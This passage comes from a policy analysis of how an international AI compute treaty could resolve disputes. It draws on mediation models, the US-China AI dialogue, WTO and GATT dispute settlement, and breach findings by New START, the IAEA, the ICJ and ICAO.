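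The subjects did not react as sharply as this, but they rejected enough proposals to cancel the mediator's advantage. Small individual mistakes were enough to cause a lot of conflict. Two thirds of the weak subjects lost at most 5% by failing to choose the best response, while random play would have kept only a tenth to a fifth of them within that margin. Casella and colleagues also found that mediation brought no more peace when the best plan withheld nothing, so the fragility of secrecy cannot fully explain the result.

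A treaty designer should not count on a result that requires every government to be completely honest with the mediator and to accept an offer barely better than fighting. This holds even though governments have more at stake than laboratory subjects and have staff who could work out the best response.

There is one more argument for withholding information. If A and B expect talks, each may stockpile chips beforehand to bargain from strength. Casella and colleagues cite work by Meirowitz and others on the same model, which found that only mediation with withheld information resolved disputes without encouraging the sides to arm and eventually causing more conflict. Unfortunately, this is also the fragile form of mediation.

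### When a biased mediator is easier to believe

The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model knows only what the two sides tell it. Many real mediators have their own information, for example from their intelligence services, and must persuade a government that it is true. Hörner and colleagues observe that some bias in the mediator may be best in this situation, citing Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003).

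Kydd argues that neither side should believe a neutral mediator who only wants to avoid conflict when the mediator advises one side to give way because the other is ready to fight. Such a mediator has a reason to say this whether or not the other side is ready to fight. A mediator who shares a government's interests would not ask that government to make a needless concession, so the mediator is more credible when recommending one.

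Suppose A threatens to cut off B's chips unless B opens three data centres, and a mediator knows whether A is bluffing. The mediator would lose 10 from an embargo. If it is neutral, it loses nothing when B opens the data centres, so it will say that A is serious even when it knows A is bluffing. If it is B's ally, it might lose 2 when B concedes. It will then advise B to concede only if A is serious and to hold firm otherwise, so B can act on its advice.

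This is compatible with the usual demand for a neutral broker because the two papers are about different jobs. A mediator that works only with what A and B confide has no obvious need for bias, and each side might refuse to confide in the other's ally. But if a mediator brings its own evidence, the side receiving the bad news needs to trust it. B could have a friendly state deliver warnings about A, and A could have one of its own friends deliver warnings about B. A neutral office could perhaps become credible instead by building a record of telling governments when a threat was empty, but this would take years, and a new AI body would start without one.

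### Why a settlement is not a finding

The model ends when the two sides accept the proposed settlement, and it has no later stage in which someone checks whether they kept their promises. In a compute treaty, most of the trouble could come after the two sides agree.

The same secrecy that helps A and B to settle can prevent other states from enforcing the treaty. Suppose B privately admits that one of its models went 5% over the cap, and the mediator persuades A to accept a smaller run from B next year. This may be sensible for a minor breach, since a public accusation might have caused an embargo. But State C never learns that B broke the treaty, so Maggi's multilateral punishments, which rely on every partner hearing about a violation, cannot begin. If the breach was serious, A and B would have settled at the expense of everyone else the model endangers.

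Inspections can also undo a mediated settlement. Some equal splits last only because the stronger side does not know its opponent is weak. If inspectors later count B's chips and publish the total, A may learn that it could have demanded much more and look for a reason to reopen the treaty. Drafters could let inspectors confirm that B is below the cap without disclosing its total, but other states would then have less evidence to judge B's compliance for themselves.

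A mediator is better suited to disputes where finding fault would not help much, such as the one over whether generated data counts as training. If the mediator asks in private, either government might accept a definition it would never have proposed in public.

### The channel between the United States and China

The most important real test is between the United States and China, which have begun by talking directly. Their teams held a first exchange on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the exchange.

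Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, except that the US announcement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", and the US promised the next exchange "by" November while China promised it "in" November. Neither announcement gives a third party any role.

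The channel could be useful without a mediator. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could warn Beijing within minutes. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

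A warning alone would not convince Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, because Washington would say the same about a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The agent's logs might settle the matter, but sharing them could expose the company's secrets and the weaknesses the agent had found in the hospital's system. A broker could read the logs in confidence and tell Beijing only whether they were consistent with an accident. By Kydd's reasoning, Beijing might doubt a broker known to value calm above everything. It would probably find a Chinese expert, or one from a friendly country, more convincing.

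The governments also have to decide when to use the channel. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defines an incident and who will staff each end. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

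A commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, went further. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested that the November round should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a government that fails to report. Dealing with a failure to report would take more than a telephone line. If Beijing accused Washington of hiding an incident, someone would have to establish whether the incident had passed the reporting threshold and when American officials learned of it.

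Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering the launch of a "major military operation", which is a much narrower category. As reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control and did not specifically mention the military.

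No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors cannot check a promise until the two governments agree on its wording, and a mediator could help with that now, before there is anything to enforce. It could ask each side separately whether a human must approve every target or only the start of an operation, then draft a sentence that both would sign.

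The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, and the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Wider tensions make ambitious terms unlikely. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A broker between the two countries would therefore be more useful at first for work on definitions and incident reports than for work on a training cap.

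### Who could act as the broker

Some go-betweens are already at work. Yuyuan Tantian mentions third-party organisations that travel between the two countries, and participants in "track two" talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials. It does not name the organisations or describe what they pass on. Governments can easily disown an unofficial contact, so it is a low-risk way to find out whether an idea would be welcome. For the same reason, neither government would be likely to tell a private institute how many chips it has in reserve, and the institute's withdrawal might not worry anyone.

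Singapore, Norway and Finland sponsored the AI governance convention and joint call that governments discussed in the autumn. Those proposals are about standards and verification, which is different from passing confidential messages between Washington and Beijing. A small state could offer private meetings and would have few ambitions of its own in an AI race, but it might depend on American chips or Chinese trade. A government that wanted its own convention adopted would also have a stake in the terms it proposed.

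A large state could put more pressure on the parties and perhaps pay for part of a settlement. Jimmy Carter's mediation between Egypt and Israel at Camp David is an example. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that the United States is neither unbiased nor powerless when it mediates, but they model a mediator who has no money and favours neither side. They defend this choice by noting that single states make up less than a third of the mediators in mediated crises. In a dispute between the United States and China, no outside state could put that sort of pressure on both, so the broker would probably have to rely on confidentiality alone.

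The UN Secretary-General could call both governments to a meeting and explain why more easily than most. Under the model, the office has a weakness, because a Secretary-General can hardly be seen to give up on peace. Washington's hostility to global governance of AI might matter less for a mediator than for a tribunal, because a mediator claims no authority over AI. American officials could still suspect that private talks were a first step towards UN rules.

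The treaty could also assign mediation to its own secretariat, which would know the technical details. B would then worry that anything it admitted to the mediators in private would soon reach the inspectors. Separate staff and locked files might reassure it, but whenever the inspectors suspected a breach, they would need evidence and press for what the mediators knew.

Having several willing brokers would not necessarily help. If B can bluff to a Singaporean envoy, let the talks collapse, and start again with a Norwegian one, it risks little by exaggerating its strength. A and B might do better to name one mediator before any dispute arises and agree on how long they must wait before trying another.

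## What trade dispute settlement shows about binding rulings

If mediation between A and B fails, the compute treaty may collapse. At the WTO, a complaining government can ask for a ruling when mediation fails. The WTO also reviews its members' trade policies and runs committees where governments complain to one another, but neither leads to a ruling. Its system of binding rulings broke down in December 2019, and an earlier trade system operated for decades with rulings that the losing government could veto. Trade disputes therefore offer some evidence of what a binding ruling adds to information and negotiation.

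### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU), which governments agreed in 1994, sets out the procedure. A government that thinks another has broken the trade rules first asks for consultations, confidential talks between the two. They can bring in a mediator at any point, and if both agree, mediation can continue during the legal case. If the talks fail, the complainant can ask for a panel, normally three people from other countries. The panel establishes the facts, interprets the rules and decides whether the defendant broke them. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven people, three of whom hear each case.

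WTO rulings are binding because of a voting rule. A panel's report takes effect when the WTO's members adopt it, and unless someone appeals, they must adopt it if even one member at the meeting wants them to. A report can therefore be rejected only if the winner agrees to reject it. The same rule applies to setting up a panel, except that the defendant can delay it by one meeting. India used this delay in May 2026, when China complained about Indian tariffs on solar and information technology products. The members set up the panel in June, according to Kanth's *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (2026). In November the United States objected to a panel on its tariffs on Brazilian goods, as McLoone reported in *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil* (2026), but Brazil can get the panel by asking again.

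The DSU has a deadline for each stage:

| Stage | Official limit |
|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before the complainant can ask for a panel, or 20 if the case is urgent |
| Panel | Normally six months to report to the two sides, or three if urgent |
| Appeal | Normally 60 days, and never more than 90 |
| Adoption | 60 days after a panel's report, or 30 after an appeal report |
| Time to comply | Normally no more than 15 months after adoption |
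| Arbitration over the amount of retaliation | 60 days after the time to comply runs out |

When a case is appealed, the DSU allows about 12 months from the panel's creation to the adoption of a report. Consultations add two months, the period for compliance adds 15, and arbitration adds two, so the complainant must wait about 31 months before it can retaliate, even if everyone keeps to the timetable.

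Real cases can take much longer. The EU complained on 18 February 2022 that Chinese courts were stopping European companies from defending their patents abroad, according to Rouse's *Chinese SEP practices under WTO challenge*. The panel gave the two sides its final report three years later, on 21 February 2025, and allowed nearly seven more weeks for translation, as Third World Network reported. The EU appealed on 22 April, and the decision came 90 days later, on 21 July. By then the case had taken three years and five months, and China's period for complying had not yet begun. In this one case, nearly all of the delay came before the appeal.

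The WTO enforces none of this itself. A government that loses can simply carry on, and the complainant can then ask for compensation, which the loser need not offer, or for permission to retaliate, usually by raising its own tariffs on the loser's goods. In 2000 the WTO's members adopted a ruling against an American law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying the copyright owners. In June 2026 the case was still on the agenda, and the United States had just filed addendum 246 to its status report. The EU's reply, in the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), was that it would like to resolve the case "as soon as possible". (The EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service.)

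A ruling also restrains the winner. Under the DSU, members may not decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules or retaliate without permission. If the loser disputes the amount of retaliation, an arbitrator limits it to the harm the breach is doing, and the retaliation must stop when the breach does. In 1999 the United States wanted to retaliate against $520 million of European trade a year over the EU's rules on banana imports, and the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. Other governments cared a great deal about this restraint when they negotiated the DSU, because in the 1980s the United States had often judged foreign trade practices under its own law and threatened tariffs without asking anyone.

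According to *Enforcement of Multilateral Trade Regulation by Non-State Actors* (Alexovičová, 2024), governments rarely go through with even permitted retaliation, partly because it raises prices in their own countries. The timetable is also flawed, because the members are supposed to grant permission to retaliate within 30 days after the time to comply runs out, but a panel on whether the loser has complied takes 90 days. Governments avoid this problem by agreeing on the order of the steps, as the EU and Indonesia did in June 2026 in a dispute over palm oil.

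### Reviews and committees that give no verdict

Under the Trade Policy Review Mechanism, WTO staff write a report on each member's trade policy, the government under review writes its own, and the other members question it at a meeting. The largest traders have a review every three years, and the others every five or seven. Under the mechanism's terms, reviews are not a basis for enforcing obligations or bringing disputes, which may make governments more willing to answer questions. Alexovičová thinks a review can still shame a government into complying by exposing policies that conflict with WTO law.

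The staff also publish regular overviews of trade measures. The WTO overview from late 2025 reported that tariffs had risen sharply. Governments already knew this, because the United States had announced its increases publicly, but they still wanted rulings. Members started 13 disputes in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026), and six of that year's complaints concerned the Trump administration's tariffs, according to WorldTradeLaw.net's *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). Some of these complaints may have been meant mainly as political signals, but even those use the idea that a panel could declare the tariffs illegal.

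Committees deal with narrower complaints. Of the two busiest, one covers food safety and animal and plant health, and the other covers technical regulations such as labelling rules. Members must notify each other of many new regulations while they are still drafts. If a draft pesticide limit would shut out another country's fruit, the exporting government can raise a "specific trade concern" at the next meeting, and other exporting governments may support it. The committee does not rule on the concern, but the regulating government explains its draft and sometimes changes it.

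Between 1995 and 2022, members raised well over a thousand concerns in these two committees. In the same period they started 615 formal disputes on all subjects, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023*, and only a small share were about health measures or technical regulations. *In the Shadow of the DSU* (Horn, Mavroidis and Wijkström, 2013) found that few of these concerns ever became formal disputes.

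The number of concerns the committees resolve is harder to determine, because when nobody mentions a concern again, the regulator may have changed its rule or the exporter may have given up. Raising a concern also takes a government a few minutes at a meeting, while a dispute can take years of legal work, so the number of concerns isn't directly comparable to the number of disputes. Even so, the committees let governments deal with a lot of trade friction while a regulation is still easy to change.

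All of this relies on governments reporting what they do. Members have complained in the WTO's Goods Council that compliance with reporting duties is weakening, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms*. At the same council, China drew attention to renegotiation as another way of avoiding disputes. A member that no longer wants to keep a tariff promise can negotiate its way out, so it has less need to pretend that the promise was unclear. China counted 58 such negotiations since the WTO began, with 29 concluded and 18 still going on.

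### GATT and the loser's veto

Before the WTO, governments settled trade disputes under the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). GATT had panels too, but a panel's report took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing government could block it. Until 1989, a defendant could also stop a panel from forming.

Even so, defendants mostly did not ignore the system. In *Enforcing International Trade Law* (1993), the American trade lawyer Robert Hudec examined 207 complaints from 1948 to 1989. He found that governments with a valid complaint got full or partial satisfaction roughly nine times in ten. This figure somewhat overstates the system's success, because it counts partial satisfaction as a success and leaves out complaints that Hudec did not consider valid. The results also got worse in the 1980s, when governments brought far more cases.

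In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2000), Busch and Reinhardt found that most GATT and WTO disputes ended before a panel ruled, and that complainants tended to get their best terms in these early settlements. A defendant that settled early avoided a public finding against it. If it waited and lost, it had already suffered the embarrassment and could block the report, so it had less reason to concede. A complainant could therefore gain more from the threat of a ruling than from the ruling itself.

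In later work, Busch and Reinhardt found that complainants won full concessions more often under the WTO than under GATT, and that rich countries gained most from the change. This suggests that binding rulings help complainants, but mainly governments that can afford good trade lawyers. Trade rules also expanded in 1995 to cover services and intellectual property, among other changes, so binding rulings may not explain all of the improvement.

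GATT's weakness may also have given powerful complainants an excuse to act alone, an effect that settlement statistics don't show. In the 1980s, American officials complained that other governments were blocking rulings, and they used this to justify retaliating on their own judgement. In the compute case, A might make the same argument for its chip embargo if B could veto a finding.

### Appeals since December 2019

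The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments, arguing that the tribunal had exceeded its mandate and ignored its 90-day deadline, and by December 2019 too few members remained. WTO governments cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal that nobody can hear stays pending indefinitely. A losing government can therefore veto the ruling, much as it could under GATT, by filing what is called an "appeal into the void".

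On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the WTO Appellate Body for the 100th time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). Kanth reports that 130 members support the proposal to fill the seats. The United States says that its fundamental concerns have not been met and that reform must come first. It has also made use of the vacancy by appealing to the non-functioning body in February 2026, after losing a case about tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

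Counts of these appeals differ. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the director of the WTO's legal affairs division put the total at 25 in September 2026, including four in the previous year. Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*, citing the WTO, gives 32 panel rulings by April 2025. One appeal can cover several complainants' cases, which may explain the gap.

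Losing governments do not always block rulings by appealing. In the two years to March 2026, WTO members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes among themselves, according to a WTO release carried by EIN Presswire, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) likewise found that between 2020 and 2022 some governments gave up their right to appeal, while others went to arbitration or appealed to the defunct Appellate Body. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, has called it a myth that the system is not functioning, but she added that people are right to worry about rulings left in limbo by appeals that cannot be heard.

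Governments are bringing fewer cases. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases by October 2026, apparently counting from the start of the paralysis. That is about eight a year, compared with an average of 22 a year from 1995 to 2022.

In 2020, some members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It uses a clause in the DSU that lets two governments agree to binding arbitration. Its members promise in advance to send appeals to three arbitrators from a pool of ten. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement reached 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The EU and its 27 countries make up 28 of the 62, and China, Japan, Britain and Brazil also belong.

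The arrangement binds only its members, so it does not help in a dispute with the United States, India or Indonesia. India objects that a successful substitute would reduce the pressure on the United States to restore the WTO's Appellate Body, as Lari-Williams explains in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (2026). Indonesia turned down repeated invitations from the EU and appealed a raw materials dispute to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026). A government that expects to lose has little reason to give up its ability to block a ruling by appealing it.

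By March 2026 the arbitrators had decided two appeals, one about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe and the other in the EU's patent case against China. In the patent case, they reversed a panel ruling in China's favor and held that the WTO's intellectual property agreement implies a duty not to frustrate the protection of patents in other members' territories. Syam (2026), in *WTO arbitration on China’s standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance*, argues that this reading could open legitimate public-interest policies to challenge. The United States accuses the arrangement of the same overreach that it saw in the Appellate Body. Even if the arbitrators were right, a tribunal that finds duties the text only implies may lose the support of governments that never meant to accept them.

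### Rivalry and the longer decline

The loss of the Appellate Body was not the only change after 2019. Comerma (2026), in *Litigating Rivalry*, counted every WTO complaint against China, the EU, Russia and the United States up to September 2025. Added together, the figures show that complaints were falling long before the collapse:

| Period | Complaints against the four powers | Of these, against the United States |
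|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 80 | 50 |
| 2001–2005 | 65 | 41 |
| 2006–2010 | 56 | 19 |
| 2011–2015 | 45 | 14 |
| 2016–2020 | 51 | 32 |
| 2021–2025 | 30 | 9 |

The rise in cases in 2016–2020 came largely from disputes over the first Trump administration's trade policies. Complaints against the United States then fell by more than two thirds, which fits the idea that governments saw little point in suing a country that could block the result. But Comerma also says that China has learned to design industrial policies that are harder to challenge under WTO law, and that the EU and the United States have turned to tariffs and trade weapons of their own. Given these changes in how the powers compete, governments might have brought fewer cases even if all seven seats on the Appellate Body had been filled.

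A tribunal may receive fewer cases because it is accurate, as in Maggi and Staiger's model, or because it can do nothing for the governments that would bring them.

Resolution rates are also inconclusive. Comerma classes 46% of complaints against the United States as resolved, 47% against China and 52% against the EU. "Resolved" includes complaints that the complainant withdrew and cases where the panel required nothing more of the defendant. The percentages also cover all years since 1995, so they cannot show whether governments resolved fewer disputes after 2019.

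### Whether negotiation needs a ruling behind it

One reading of this evidence is that governments resolve most trade disputes through information and negotiation. They take more complaints to committees than to panels, they usually gave way under GATT even though they had a veto, and they have kept settling disputes since 2019. Agreements outside the WTO seem to fit this reading too. Claussen's *The Future of Trade Agreement Dispute Settlement Provisions* reports that of 727 trade agreements, 80% provide for consultations, 46% for arbitration and only 5% for a standing court. But governments have rarely started formal disputes under any of them, and they often deal with potential disputes in subcommittees.

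A competing explanation is that governments negotiate seriously because they expect a ruling if they don't. Comerma cites a study by Kucik which found that earlier rulings make early settlement significantly more likely in later disputes. Both sides can use those rulings to predict what a panel would probably decide. Panels since 2019 have continued to rely on the Appellate Body's old decisions, according to *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, published by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, so governments negotiating today still benefit from a quarter of a century of case law. If that case law is why governments keep settling, the damage from losing the Appellate Body will appear slowly, as governments run into questions that the old cases do not answer.

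We cannot decide between these readings by counting settlements, because their terms may change while the number stays the same. Suppose an illegal tariff is worth 10 to the government that imposes it, a panel has an 80% chance of ruling against the tariff, and fighting the case costs 1. If the government must obey the ruling, it expects $0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 1$ from fighting, so it will give up as much as 9 to settle. If it can appeal into the void, it keeps the tariff either way but loses 3 in goodwill if the panel rules against it. It then expects $10 - 0.8 \times 3 - 1 = 6.6$ from fighting, so it will give up at most 3.4 to settle.

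If both disputes ended in a settlement, they would look the same in the WTO's statistics, but the exporter would get much less in the second. With no panel, the government would concede only as much as publicity could pressure it to, and it could keep claiming that the tariff was legal.

On balance, the evidence suggests that negotiation works better when a ruling is available if talks fail. Governments know these procedures from experience, and they still want the option of a ruling. Sixty-two of them set up a replacement tribunal, and governments tend to put stronger dispute procedures into more ambitious trade agreements. They may be wrong about what they need, but the committees' large caseload is not good evidence that they are, because an exporter that raised a concern there could usually take it to a panel next.

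However, a ruling does not seem to need much force to settle a dispute. GATT panels could only issue findings that the loser might refuse to accept, and this was often enough. In both periods when trade rulings were weak, a panel could still form in most cases and reach a view on who was right. Governments have not tried running the trade system on information alone for any length of time. The trade record therefore gives more support for doing without an appeal court or automatic adoption of rulings than for doing without anyone to say who broke the rules.

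### Where a compute treaty would differ from a trade agreement

Suppose the compute treaty copied the DSU, and A complained on the day B began its forbidden run. B would finish in about a month, while the two governments were still in their 60 days of consultations. The DSU's fast track for urgent cases, such as those involving perishable goods, would not help much, since the panel still has three months to report. After the full 31 months the case might hardly matter, because even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, B could by then train an equally able model with about $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, well within the cap.

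Drafters could shorten the deadlines, but a careful ruling in a month would be very difficult. They could also let the body order a pause while it investigates, a power the DSU does not provide. At a rental price of, say, $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a month would cost B about $144 million. That loss may be tolerable if the suspicion turns out to be mistaken, but B would also worry that its rivals might keep training during the pause, or raise suspicions in order to stop B while they train.

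Secrecy is another big difference. A tariff is public, and the exporter who pays it will complain to its own government. Alexovičová observes that few, if any, WTO disputes lack a trader behind them. When B trains a model in secret, no company loses business and has a reason to complain. The WTO also has no official who can bring a case, so a breach can last until a member is willing to challenge it. A compute treaty with the same rule would depend on states to bring cases, and they may prefer to keep their intelligence secret.

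Governments may also refuse to let anyone judge what they do in the name of security. In 2022 WTO panels rejected the American argument that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to decide such matters, and it appealed to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases. The WTO's annual report lists the growing use of security exceptions among the system's problems, according to MLex. Most trade disputes have nothing to do with security, but under a compute treaty a government could make the security argument in almost every case that mattered.

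The remedies would need the most rethinking. A WTO ruling requires the losing country to change its policy, but the country normally owes nothing for past violations. If an illegal tariff is worth $100 million a year and the country removes it at the end of its time to comply, 29 months after the complaint, it keeps about $240 million. Trading nations can accept this because the gain stops when the tariff is removed. But B could secretly keep a copy of the model and continue to gain from it, and any harm the model had already done would remain.

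The cap on retaliation would also be hard to copy. A WTO arbitrator can estimate how much trade the complainant lost because of a breach, but there is no agreed way to measure the danger B's model poses to A. The rule that retaliation must end with the breach would be hard to apply too. If B cannot prove that it has deleted the model, A can say that the breach is continuing and keep its chip embargo in place indefinitely. If the breach is instead taken to have ended with the training run, A would have to lift the embargo almost as soon as it began.

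## Choosing who declares a breach

The trade record suggests that a compute treaty should have someone to decide whether a state broke the rules, even if nobody can enforce the decision. The drafters could let each member state judge for itself, or give the job to a council of governments, a court of independent judges, or the technical agency that runs the inspections. The choice depends on how soon the members need a decision, how much technical knowledge it takes, which governments could block it, and whether the losing state is likely to accept it.

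### Each state judges for itself

New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had no judge to rule on breaches. Officials from the two countries discussed questions about compliance in a confidential commission that could act only by consensus. A similar commission had helped settle disputes under the first START treaty, but the arrangement worked only if both governments took part.

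By 2022 they no longer did. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia refused to reschedule inspections after a pause for the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the commission had not met since October 2021. In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying, the first time the US had formally accused Russia of this under the treaty. Russia suspended its participation a month later, citing Western support for Ukraine as the main reason.

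No other government could delay or veto the American finding, and the State Department already had specialists who understood the treaty. But Russia could easily dismiss the finding because it came from the other party to the dispute. This may not matter much in a treaty with only two members, since each mainly has to decide for itself whether to stay. It would matter a great deal in the compute treaty, because State C would have little reason to believe either State A or State B, and A would also be choosing B's punishment.

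### A council of governments

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), governments decide whether a state has breached its obligations, but they receive a report from the agency's own inspectors. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, the inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct the problem and reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Of the Board's 35 member states, 13 have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22 for two years. The Board can make a finding by majority vote, so no single government can veto one.

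In 2018 the agency began investigating traces of uranium at undeclared Iranian sites. In June 2024 the Board censured Iran for not cooperating, by 20 votes to two with 12 abstentions, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. Russia and China voted against. The inspectors sent member states a damning report on 31 May 2025, and on 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, as Reuters reported in the Kyabram Free Press.

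The Board based its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), on Iran's failure to cooperate, including its lack of credible explanations for the uranium particles. The Board did not say that Iran was building a bomb, and the inspectors had been unable to establish whether the programme was "exclusively peaceful", according to UN Geneva (2025). A compute treaty could use the same approach, because showing that B kept inspectors out of a building is much easier than showing what B's chips were doing inside it.

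Iran announced a new enrichment plant the same day and rejected what it called a "political resolution", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that when the Board passed another resolution in November, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume at the bombed sites. The inspectors therefore lost one way to get the information the Board had demanded.

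The Board took another 15 months after the finding to report Iran to the Security Council. Reporting Iran required a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, and the Board passed it in September 2026. China, Russia and Niger voted against it, and eight countries abstained (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool". This complaint was easier to believe because the United States, one of the resolution's four sponsors, had bombed Iran.

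The Board itself was not especially slow, since it made its finding 12 days after the inspectors' report and most of the seven years before that went on trying to get answers from Iran. Its members are diplomats who rely on the inspectors for technical knowledge, though a clear report puts pressure on them. In a statement published by its Vienna mission, Australia told the Board that ignoring such an unequivocal case would undermine the Board's role. But Russia and China voted against Iran's accusers each time, and both have a veto in the Security Council.

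Governments had found a way around that veto ten years earlier. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it agreed that a party could report a serious breach, and that UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only help bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China denied that the move was valid. The procedure resembles the WTO rule that members adopt a panel's report unless they all agree to reject it.

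### An independent tribunal

WTO panels are close to independent courts, but they rule mostly on trade. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has also judged how a great power acted on a security matter. In April 1984 Nicaragua complained to the court that the United States was mining its harbours and arming the Contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The United States replied that a war still in progress was a matter for the Security Council. It withdrew from the case after the judges decided in November that they could hear it.

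In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. The United States refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. It had already ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

No state could veto the judgment, although the United States could block its enforcement. The judges had to establish the facts of a secret war without the United States taking part. They were careful, and declined to hold the United States responsible for the Contras' own abuses because the evidence did not show enough American control. A tribunal on AI would have the same difficulty establishing the facts if B left the case and withheld its logs.

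The court took more than two years to reach its final ruling, but within 31 days it had issued an interim order for the United States to stop blocking access to Nicaragua's ports. B's forbidden run would last about a month. A tribunal with the power to issue interim orders could perhaps order B to pause the run before it finished, if the tribunal could sit within days and act on thin evidence.

### A technical agency that sits as a court

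The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, works mostly on technical standards for flying. Its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, also allows ICAO's Council of 36 states to rule on disputes about the treaty, though a state cannot vote on its own case.

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Investigators from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine concluded that the missile was a Russian-made Buk. Australia and the Netherlands, whose citizens together made up most of the dead, filed a complaint against Russia with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in March 2022. Russia took part in the proceedings at first but left in June 2024, saying it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction in the case, according to Meduza (2025).

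The Council continued without Russia and, on 12 May 2025, voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO's statement. The complainants had alleged a breach of Article 3 bis, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This was the first time the Council had ruled on the substance of a dispute between members, according to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case*.

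The Council still had to decide on a remedy. The Netherlands and Australia asked it to make Russia negotiate with them under the Council's supervision, the Russian state agency TASS reported. The Kremlin rejected the finding as biased, but in September 2025 Russia appealed to the ICJ, as the Chicago Convention allows. The appeal means Russia thought the ruling worth overturning, though not that it accepted the ruling.

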